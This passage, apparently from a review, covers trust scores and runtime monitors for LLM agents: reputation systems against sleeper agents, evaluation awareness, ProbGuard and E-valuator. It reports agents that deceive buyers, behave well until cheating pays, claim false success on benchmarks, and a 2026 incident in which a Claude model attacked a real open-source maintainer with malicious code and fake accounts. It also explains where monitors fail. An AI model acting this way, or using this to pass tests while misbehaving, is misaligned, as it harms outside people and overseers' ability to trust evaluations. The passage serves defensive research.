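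In one experiment, five parties negotiated 20 times in a row. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one party secretly tried to prevent any deal. After each negotiation, the language models counted acts such as keeping a commitment or going back on a stated condition, and a program computed the scores. In the main setting, the honest parties gave the saboteur the lowest score in 89.5% to 95.4% of their assessments.

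The saboteur averaged 0.42 to 0.51, close to a stranger's score, because the models recorded little evidence against it. The honest parties averaged 0.75 to 0.80. An alarm set at 0.3 would usually have missed the saboteur, but comparing the parties with each other revealed it.

Giving the models the scores did not help much by itself. In a second setting, groups running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal in 45.5% of negotiations without scores and 35.5% with them. Adding instructions on how to use the scores raised the rate to 68.5%. With the same instructions but every score fixed at 0.5, the rate was 49.0%, so most of the gain depended on the information in the scores. Each of these figures is uncertain by roughly 5 to 10 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained almost nothing from the instructions, reaching a deal in 45.0% of negotiations without them and 46.0% with them.

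Reputation has a larger effect when bad agents misbehave constantly. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents answer exam questions, with three of the five prompted to mislead the others. The groups got 83.0% right with a reputation system and 33.3% without it. This system also uses a beta score with forgetting, but the misleading agents never built up a good record first, so the experiment does not test how well the system handles a change in an agent's behaviour.

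The agents in that system also share their opinions of each other. Each agent keeps separate scores for another agent's work and its honesty as a witness, and gives second-hand reports less weight than its own observations. But each report contains the witness's whole tally, so an agent that asks the same witness twice counts much of the same evidence twice.

### Trust that rises slowly and falls fast

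*DynaTrust*, the defence against sleeper agents, makes scores fall quickly by multiplying bad evidence by a penalty. It has no forgetting factor. A small language model screens every instruction one agent sends another, and doubtful ones go to a jury of other agents. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to its own trust score and stated confidence. The verdict updates the sender's score. If that score drops below 0.3, the system replaces the agent with a fresh copy.

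The tests covered four multi-agent frameworks with five language models each. The workload mixed five ordinary coding tasks with every attack. The table gives averages, and its figures for blocked attacks exclude those that the underlying model refused without help.

| | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks flagged | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0% | – | 85.4% |
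| Removal after the first failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| *DynaTrust* without trust scores | 80.2% | 6.6% | – |
| *DynaTrust* | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

The trust scores improved both detection and false alarms. They raised the likelihood ratio of a flag from about 12 to about 42.

However, these tests reveal little about agents that turn bad late. The attacks came at random points among the ordinary tasks, so the agents did not first build up a long clean record. Even so, in a case study with 20 attacks over 100 turns, the system did not remove the agent until turn 69, though the agent's score had first dropped sharply at turn 7.

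A long clean record would delay removal further, because the good evidence accumulates. The next table shows how many bad runs in a row would bring an agent's score below 0.3. The paper does not give the size of its penalty, so the table assumes a penalty of 20 and the starting point of beta reputation.

| Scoring rule | After 20 good runs | After 200 good runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain count | 49 | 469 |
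| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 12 | 13 |
| Penalty of 20 | 3 | 24 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |

With the penalty alone, an agent with a record ten times as long can misbehave eight times as often before the system removes it. Forgetting almost eliminates this advantage.

### What the penalty costs an honest agent

Removing an agent after its first failed check is the harshest possible penalty. In the *DynaTrust* tests, it blocked 2.4 percentage points more attacks than *DynaTrust*, but the share of ordinary tasks completed was 18.4 points lower. With five ordinary tasks per attack, that is about 38 lost tasks for each additional attack blocked. The ratio would be much higher in normal use, where attacks are rarer.

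A penalty of 20 is also hard on an honest agent. After ten good runs, its beta reputation score is 0.92. One ordinary mistake then lowers it to 0.34, and the agent needs 178 more good runs to get back to 0.9. Without the penalty it would need seven. A new agent that makes a mistake in any of its first eight runs falls below 0.3 at once.

Adding a forgetting factor of 0.9 makes the score recover faster but also makes it more fragile. If an agent with a long clean record makes two mistakes within 21 runs of each other, its score falls below 0.3. For an honest agent that makes a mistake in 2% of its runs, about a third of mistakes are followed by another within 21 runs.

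The penalty also magnifies the judge's errors. At a penalty of 20, with no forgetting, the score of an agent that never does anything wrong still eventually falls below 0.3 if the judge wrongly flags more than about 10% of its runs. When *DynaTrust* used only its jury, without the first screening or the trust scores, it flagged 10% to 22% of ordinary tasks, depending on the framework and model.

An operator can reduce these problems by tracking an agent's failure rate separately from the probability that it is a sleeper, since a failed unit test is only weak evidence that it is one.

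Replacing a removed agent with a fresh copy also makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the work can continue. This is a good remedy if hostile text has got into the agent's memory, because the copy starts without that memory. But if the fault is in the model itself, the copy has the same fault and a clean score. In the case study, the replacement's score was about 0.95 within three turns.

### Short records and separate kinds of work

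A reputation score of 0.92 can come from ten good runs or from a much longer record with some failures. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026) account for this by using a lower confidence bound for high-stakes decisions. When two agents write contradictory facts to a shared memory, their system decides which claim to keep by combining how recent each claim is, how good the evidence is and how often the agent has been right before.

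The bound they use, the Wilson lower bound, is roughly the lowest success rate that is still plausible given the record. For an agent with n correct results and no errors, the formula reduces to

n / (n + 3.84)

The score is the same as if 3.84 imaginary failures were added to the agent's record. Ten correct results out of ten therefore count as 0.72, and 100 out of 100 count as 0.96.

| Correct results | Beta reputation | Lower bound |
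| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 99 of 100 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The lower bound is useful for deciding whether an agent's record is good enough, but it is a poor prior because it is deliberately low. An agent with ten clean runs has a lower bound of 0.72, and a monitor that used this as the probability of a good run would put the chance of failure at more than a quarter. The formula is also undefined for an agent without a record. Jlassi and colleagues give new agents a neutral score of 0.5, but the lower bound after a single correct result is only 0.21. If a high-stakes gate accepted the neutral score and then switched to the lower bound, an agent's score would fall after its first success.

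Trust scores in this system also drift toward 0.5 over time, with the distance halving every 30 days. Without new results, a score of 0.96 falls to 0.73 after one month and 0.56 after three. Over the same periods, a score of 0.10 rises to 0.30 and 0.45.

A track record's age is a crude guide to whether it is stale. A month-old record may be nearly as good as new if the model, tools and instructions have stayed the same, but even last week's may be of little use if the developer replaced the model yesterday. Instead of relying on age, an operator could reduce the weight of old runs whenever the model, tools or instructions change. The score should then move towards the base rate for similar agents, which is rarely 50%.

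Jlassi and colleagues also keep a separate score for each kind of work, so an agent with an excellent record in coding starts at 0.5 on its first medical task. This stops an agent from using a reputation earned in easy work to overrule a specialist in another field. But each record is shorter. If an agent has 100 correct results spread evenly over ten kinds of work, the lower bound for each is 0.72, instead of 0.96 for a single combined record. One compromise would be to count the overall record as a few imaginary runs in each new kind of work, so that direct experience soon outweighs it.

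Only outcomes judged from outside the system can change these scores, so agents can't raise their own scores by reporting high confidence or raise each other's by agreeing.

The main evidence that the scores help is a synthetic test with known answers. With trust scores, the system settled 58% of conflicts, and in 12.7% of those it chose a wrong claim even though the right one was available. When Jlassi and colleagues set every trust score to 0.5, the system settled only 33%, and the error rate rose to 15.5%. They did not test the lower bound or the 30-day half-life separately.

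### Agents that behave well until it pays not to

Counting good runs works best if agents behave the same way whatever their reputation. An agent that behaves well to gain trust is a harder problem. Padia, Vaidya and Mangrulkar (2025), in *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT*, simulated a network of 16 connected devices, such as sensors, about five of them malicious. In one scenario, the malicious devices behaved perfectly for the first 25 rounds and then attacked the others.

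Padia and colleagues measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged devices that are malicious with the share of malicious devices that get flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. The three defences they compared scored between 0.8 and 1.0 before the change and between 0.11 and 0.16 afterwards. Flagging every device would have scored 0.48, so the trust scores had become actively misleading.

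The network already used a beta score that fell faster than it rose, but this did not help, partly because malicious devices could lower the scores of honest ones. By the end, the system had classified all honest devices as malicious. The three defences could change only how many devices took part in decisions, not how the network calculated trust. The results also come from a single random seed. The simulation is therefore strong evidence against letting agents rate each other without checks, but weaker evidence about a monitor that relies on its own observations.

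Language models can also recognise when a reputation is about to lose its value. In Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The sellers had instructions to maximise profit and could advertise low-quality goods as high-quality ones. When Lei and colleagues asked the sellers to imagine that the current round was the last and that their reputation would then disappear, every seller chose to sell low-quality goods.

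This was a hypothetical question with two possible answers, so it does not show that every seller cheated in the actual market, where about 13% of sales were deceptive. But the sellers' written reasoning did turn more towards deception in rounds 8 to 10. Lei and colleagues cite research by Cabral and Hortaçsu that found similar behaviour in people. Negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

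Reputation also had little effect in this market because buyers could afford everything on offer, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. Sellers earned $6 per item by cheating and $4 by selling high-quality goods honestly. In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved the claim false. The deposit for a high-quality claim was $8, which turned the $6 gain from cheating into a $2 loss. Deceptive sales fell from an average of 45.8 per simulation to 14.0, or about 3% of all sales. Unlike a bad rating, a lost deposit costs a seller as much in the last round as in the first. Deposits had no clear effect when sellers read that competitors were cutting prices. There were 8.0 deceptive sales with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between simulations.

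Both simulations show why an operator should ask what an agent could have gained by misbehaving in its past runs. After 200 clean runs on small tasks, an agent's beta reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.995. But if an agent that would misuse a payment system also behaves well on small tasks, those runs are not evidence against misuse, just as clean steps are not evidence against a backdoor whose trigger has not appeared. The operator should keep separate records for low-stakes and high-stakes work, and limit how much damage an agent can do in its first runs with a payment system, however high its score.

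## Evaluation scores as a forecast of conduct: the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 test

A newly released model has no past runs, so its trust score usually comes from evaluations, in which testers put the model in prepared situations and record what it does. In July 2026, a model whose evaluation results had looked ordinary took harmful actions against real people.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, 43 of the 122 runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those 43, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and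 created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nine runs in 43 is not a base rate for ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, the instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, though the model overstepped in some correctly configured runs too.

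Before release, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, another Claude model. A monitor that relied on this rating would have started with about the same expectations of both models. In a simulated test that AISI ran after the incident, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outside party in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%.

### What the model said and what it did

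In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer.

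After about four clarifications that the target was real, Mythos 5 usually wrote that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the attack rate to 3 in 25.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, gave the same answer but never attacked. A test that only asks a model whether an action is harmful would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1. But the size of the gap between what models say and what they do depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three models.

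Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) gives the results of Anthropic's own replays. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points in the run. That fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. In replays that started from the middle or end of the attack, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time, or 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real.

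Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of momentum. That would explain why AISI's clarifications had no effect, since they came just before the malicious submission. But the edits also differed in content, since AISI added facts and Anthropic changed the model's reasoning. Either way, the fact that an attack had begun predicted the model's next steps far better than its evaluation results did.

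Mythos 5's explanations were poor evidence. It often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human developers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, all of them concluding that the target was simulated. They also note that in a similar incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the misconduct because the model justified it in its reasoning. A monitor should therefore not rate an action as less suspicious just because the agent gives a reason for it.

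### Why the newer models' scores are hard to read

AISI's later test had 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave the model a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and the testers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
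| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly said it could not carry out the attack, so its score might be higher on an easier target. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because three-quarters of its runs ended early at the text-length limit.

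The newest Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the test more often. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Better training and a habit of behaving well whenever a situation looks like a test would both lower the attack rate, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much each contributed.

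Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would only partly solve this. A model that almost always suspects a test leaves few runs to compare against, and those may differ from the rest in other ways. A model can also recognise a test without saying so. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, showed that Mythos Preview privately suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts.

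Awareness of being tested shapes later models' choices more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a finding that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It also points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. An operator needs that estimate to correct the score.

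A model that thinks its surroundings are fake can also score worse than it should, because it may attack if it expects no real harm. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its score of 32% may overstate how often it would attack a real target.

### What a passed evaluation is worth

A pass is evidence in favour of a model only if bad models pass less often than good ones. Suppose 99% of good models pass a test but only 30% of bad ones do. A pass then cuts the odds that a model is bad by a factor of 99/30, or 3.3. If bad models often recognise the test and 90% of them pass, a pass cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.1.

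| Prior of 2% that the model is bad | 30% of bad models pass | 90% of bad models pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pass divides the odds by | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Probability after a pass | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| A failure multiplies the odds by | 70 | 10 |
| Probability after a failure | 59% | 17% |

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, a pass is almost no evidence that the model is good, but a failure is still strong evidence that it isn't, because good models rarely fail. This assumes that good models don't start to fail because they think the situation is fake, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra.

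Running more tests helps less than the multiplication rule suggests, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. Suppose half of all bad models recognise every test and always pass. Then even a thousand passes can't cut the odds that a model is bad by more than a factor of 2, because at least half of the bad models would pass them all. Passing a more realistic test that these models fail to recognise would be much stronger evidence than another thousand passes on tests of the same kind.

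### A different task can reverse the ranking

Two tests of a similar trait can rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra did worse, at 32% compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the difference may come from GPT-6 Astra's belief that AISI's tools were fake. But an operator who had seen only OpenAI's result would have expected GPT-6 Astra to be safer in AISI's scenarios too.

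The quality of a model's work could also depend on the work's stated purpose. Suppose a model completes 16% of the graded items in coding tasks described as research to make models more capable, but only 10% in matched tasks described as safety research. The first score would overstate the model's performance on the safety tasks by 60%. If an earlier version of the model had no such gap, evaluators could not predict the gap from that version's record.

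A trust score used by a monitor should therefore specify the model version and the kind of task. Some reputation systems keep a separate record for each kind of work, and this is just as useful for evaluation results.

### Whether the recorded score is right

Even on the exact task that a benchmark measures, a recorded pass may be misleading. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, checked recorded passes on two benchmarks of long computer tasks. A pass had to meet four conditions:

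- The benchmark's own grader gives a full pass when it checks the saved output again.
- The agent worked out the answer instead of copying or inventing it.
- The agent's final report contains no serious false claim of success.
- Five repeated runs all get the same grade (pass, partial or fail).

On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) met all four conditions, as did 76 of 180 (42.2%) on Terminal-Bench. The other passes are not all wrong, because the conditions are strict and results the researchers could not regrade also counted as failures. But most of the rejections did not depend on a language model's judgement. Rerunning the grader and the agent was enough to reject 77% of these other passes on Agents' Last Exam and 87% on Terminal-Bench.

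Unstable results were the main problem on Terminal-Bench, where 68 of the 180 passes came from tasks whose grade changed between runs. On the other benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts but only 12 of them all five times. One recorded pass is therefore a small sample, and an operator can estimate the success rate better by repeating the task.

Agents with similar pass counts can also behave differently. On Agents' Last Exam, Sediqin and colleagues found no traceable computation behind 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 recorded passes, compared with 1 of Opus 5's 22. This does not prove an intent to cheat. The true numbers may be higher, because the researchers' check can miss cases. When they planted correct answers in saved runs, it flagged 36 of 38 that had no source but only 2 of 45 that the agent's own code appeared to have written.

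The saved runs also contain information about honesty that the pass rate leaves out. Opus 5 made confirmed false claims of success in 17 of 97 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 55. These figures are more relevant than the pass rate to a monitor deciding whether to believe an agent that says it has finished a job.

### Why a weak prior is still worth having

Evaluations are still useful, because for a new agent they are often the only evidence available before the first run. They can also contain a warning that an overall rating leaves out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the July incidents partly to two alignment problems, reasoning biased towards finishing the task and a willingness to do harm for a narrow goal. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. An operator could have used those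 findings to set a higher prior for misbehaviour on difficult tasks with internet access, even though the overall rating for Mythos 5 was unremarkable.

A test close to the real task can be strong evidence if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. Suppose a new model behaves either like Mythos 5, which attempted delivery in 60% of AISI's simulated runs, or like Opus 5, which did so in 1%. One run without an attempt divides the odds that the model resembles Mythos 5 by about 2.5, and five such runs in independent scenarios divide them by about 90.

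The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that evaluation before release is still necessary but should not be the main means of control. It notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour appeared only later, when Anthropic monitored the model in internal use. The institute therefore favours gradual release and live monitoring.

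A weak prior does little harm if the monitor weights it correctly. Suppose a model with a 2% prior probability of being bad passes three tests, and the monitor divides the odds by 3.3 for each pass. The probability falls to 0.06%, and a later port scan with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises it only to 1.1%. If bad models usually recognise these tests, so that the monitor should divide the odds by only 1.1 for each pass, the correct probability is 1.5% before the port scan and 23% after it.

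## ProbGuard and E-valuator: two ways of scoring a run as it happens

Evaluation results are often a weak prior, so it matters a lot how a monitor uses evidence from the run itself. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest thing to a win-probability model for AI agents, a monitor that estimates at every step the probability that the rest of the run will be safe. E-valuator (December 2025, revised May 2026) leaves out the prior and measures only the strength of the evidence from the run.

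### How ProbGuard predicts a violation

A designer first defines what counts as unsafe. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard reduces each moment of a run to a symbolic state, which is a combination of answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed.

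ProbGuard then counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. In the example, the chance that an agent in the kitchen turns the stove on at the next step is 31 in 184, or 17%. The states and these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program can use the chain to calculate the probability that a run will ever reach an unsafe state.

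Suppose an agent has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step it has a 70% chance of going back, a 10% chance of running out of time and a 20% chance of neither. The chance that time runs out first is 10 / (10 + 70) = 12.5%, so the run has an 87.5% chance of staying safe, ignoring any later trips. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold the operator sets. At a threshold of 90%, it would stop the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt, but at 70% it would let the agent continue.

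Some dangerous moves may never have occurred in the past runs. To avoid treating them as impossible, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation of every move that the designer has not ruled out:

estimated chance = (times seen + 1) / (visits to the state + number of possible next states)

Suppose a state has four possible next states, one of them unsafe, and no past run has made the unsafe move. After 2 visits to the state, the formula puts the chance of that move at 17%, and after 184 visits at 0.5%. Rarely seen states therefore look dangerous, which is a reasonable precaution, but the high figure reflects a lack of data and is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. Even after 184 visits, if agents typically spend 20 steps in the state, the one imaginary observation implies a 10% chance of a violation.

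### What ProbGuard's alarms cost

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The last column of the table shows the loss in completed tasks divided by the reduction in unsafe runs.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Completed tasks lost per unsafe run avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
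| Stop the run | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Stop the run | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| Stop the run | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Stop the run | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

Warnings reduced task completion much less than stops did, because an agent warned by mistake can still finish its task. But they left more than five times as many unsafe runs as stopping at the same threshold.

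A second experiment used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. The longest warning was 38.7 seconds, with a threshold of 70%, but at that threshold ProbGuard also flagged every safe case.

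ProbGuard flagged 75% of the safe cases at a threshold of 50%. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the higher thresholds being strict. But by Ville's inequality, calibrated forecasts could produce that many false alarms at 50% only if at least 43% of all runs ended in a violation. The forecasts were probably too high for ordinary driving, perhaps because the scenarios came from a tool that generates traffic violations.

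Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculated that the driving forecasts would need 185 to 1,016 runs to be within 10 percentage points of the model's true value with 95% confidence. They also left out the imaginary observations for driving, because a guarantee with them would have required far more data. A dangerous move that did not occur in the 30 runs therefore had an estimated probability of zero.

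### Whether it matters which agent is running

ProbGuard has no trust score. The agent's identity affects the forecast only through the past runs used to build the chain, and the chain does not change during operation. If those runs come from many agents, a reliable agent and an unreliable one get the same forecast when they are in the same state.

The chain's forecast also depends only on the current state. An agent that has left the stove unattended three times gets the same forecast as one that has done so once, unless the designer adds a question about earlier incidents.

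An operator could build a separate chain for each agent, but most agents have too few runs for this. One compromise is to start each agent's chain with a limited number of imaginary steps based on the combined record of all agents.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, offer some support for sharing data between agents. They built one state diagram from the runs of four language models on a customer-service benchmark, and it could reproduce every model's runs. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure of a run more than the model does. But the test checks only whether the diagram contains each move. Two models could make the same moves at very different frequencies, and a risk forecast depends on those frequencies.

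The risk of a violation can depend heavily on the type of task. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, built a similar monitor with a separate chain for each of four kinds of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent that had reached even a mild level of risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any state. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe runs.

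A prior based on the task alone would have done about as well. Across all 357 runs in the study, violations occurred in all 100 research and communication runs, 80 of 100 data-handling runs and 6 of 157 technical runs. Flagging every run in the first two categories before it began would have caught 97% of the violations and flagged 12% of the safe runs. Some of the violations may also be harmless, because the labels depended on which tools an agent used and not, for example, on whether it had removed personal data from an email.

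### Evidence with the prior divided out

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, start with a verifier, a model that scores each step of a run. The verifier might be a language model that estimates the chance of success after every tool call. The operator also needs calibration runs, which are past runs with scores and known outcomes. For each step number, E-valuator trains a simple classifier on these runs to predict failure from all the scores so far. It then calculates

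evidence = odds of failure given the scores so far / odds of failure before the run

Suppose 20% of the calibration runs failed, which is odds of 0.25. After the third step of a new run, the classifier estimates a 50% chance of failure, which is odds of 1. The evidence is then 1 / 0.25 = 4. By Bayes' rule, this is the likelihood ratio of the whole series of scores, so scores like these are four times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Because the classifier takes all the scores together as input, it can learn that a low score after another low score adds little evidence.

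Sadhuka and colleagues set the alarm threshold from data because the classifiers only estimate the evidence. They take successful calibration runs that the classifiers have not seen and record the highest evidence each run reached. They then choose a threshold that few of these peaks exceed, with a margin for the limited sample. If the evidence were exact, they could get the threshold from Ville's inequality instead. For example, raising an alarm when the evidence reached 20 would keep false alarms below 5%.

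A run triggers the alarm if and only if its peak exceeds the threshold, so the limit on false alarms applies to the whole run, however many times the monitor checks it. Stricter limits require more successful runs for setting the threshold. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues used, a 40% limit requires at least 8 runs, a 5% limit 116 and a 1% limit 765. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

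### How well E-valuator detected wrong answers

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of general or medical questions. The agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. E-valuator kept the false-alarm rate below the chosen limit on every dataset. The table shows the results for HotpotQA, whose questions require several searches, with the false-alarm limit set at 40%.

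| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw verifier scores | 84% | 60% |
| Evidence with a threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Raw scores with a threshold from successful runs | 36% | 12% |

An alarm from E-valuator has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, compared with 1.4 for the raw scores. E-valuator's ratio is still low mainly because the verifier, on average, ranked a successful run above a failed one only 65% of the time, and no statistical method can recover information that the scores lack.

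On the MATH dataset, stopping flagged runs was also only slightly better than skipping problems at random. E-valuator kept 86% of the correct answers while using 84% of the text that the agent would otherwise have generated. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84%. On its best dataset, E-valuator kept 90% of the correct answers with 80% of the text.

A simpler method may work about as well when the scores are good. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used labelled runs to set one fixed threshold on the raw score. On mathematics problems, this method was competitive with E-valuator and flagged wrong solutions earlier, after about half of the steps. A similar rule caught only 36% of failures on HotpotQA, probably because of the quality of the verifier. With a specialised mathematics verifier and a false alarm rate near 30%,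 Schirmer and colleagues' monitors caught over 90% of a weak model's wrong solutions, but they caught only about half when the score was the model's own word probabilities.

### Why calibrated scores do not limit false alarms

Even if a verifier is calibrated, flagging every run it gives less than a 1% chance of success can flag many runs that would succeed. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier gives 9,900 out of 10,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 100 a 50% chance. Both figures are correct, so about 50 runs in each group succeed. The rule flags all 9,900 runs in the first group, including about half of all the successful runs.

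Calibration concerns what share of the runs with a given score succeed. The false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that get a low score, and it also depends on how common success is. Ville's inequality limits the false alarm rate of a calibrated forecast, but the limit rises with the prior probability of failure. Failure is so common in this example that the limit is useless.

Calibrating the verifier separately at each step does not solve the problem either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the steps of a run depend on each other, so scores calibrated at every step can still give a poorly calibrated forecast for the whole run.

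### Putting the trust score back

Because E-valuator's statistic leaves out the prior, an operator could multiply it by an agent's prior odds of failure to get the odds that the current run will fail. Sadhuka and colleagues did not propose or test this combination, so the next table is only an illustration based on Bayes' rule. It compares an alarm that goes off when the odds of failure reach even with one that uses the same threshold for all agents, a statistic of 10, which limits false alarms to 10%.

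| Agent's failure rate before the run | Evidence needed for even odds | Good runs stopped at even odds, at most | Chance of failure when the evidence reaches 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 | 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.3% | 34% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 43% | 81% |

With an alarm at even odds, any agent's stopped run is at least as likely to fail as to succeed, but the monitor may stop up to 43% of the good runs of the agent that fails 30% of the time. A single limit on the evidence protects every agent's good runs equally, but the chance of failure at the alarm then differs between agents. When the evidence only just reaches the limit of 10, a run by the most reliable agent is still 91% likely to succeed, while a run by the least reliable agent may continue until its chance of failure is about 80%.

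A better verifier reduces this conflict, but only a perfect one would remove it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for groups of people with different base rates. Unless prediction is perfect, calibrated risk scores cannot have the same average in both groups for both the good cases and the bad cases.

An operator who wants to minimise the total harm from errors should use the probability of failure and set the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is. If a missed failure is nine times as bad as a false stop, the threshold is 10%. The agent that fails 30% of the time is then above the threshold before its first step, so it should not do the task without closer supervision. A single limit makes more sense if the trust scores are unreliable or if a marketplace has promised all developers equal treatment.

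Adding the prior also makes errors in the evidence more harmful. If E-valuator's estimates are all twice as high as they should be, its threshold doubles too, because it is set using estimates from successful runs that have the same error. But the odds for a particular agent would be wrong by a factor of two. In the tests, the threshold from the variant of Ville's inequality gave too many false alarms on several datasets, and Sadhuka and colleagues think inaccurate estimates are the likely cause. An operator can check for this by testing whether at most 1 in 20 successful runs ever reach evidence of 20.

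The scores must also exclude the agent's record, because multiplying by the prior odds would otherwise count that record twice. Calibrating on agents with similar records helps, because otherwise a low score may partly reflect the agent's general weakness.

### From wrong answers to misconduct

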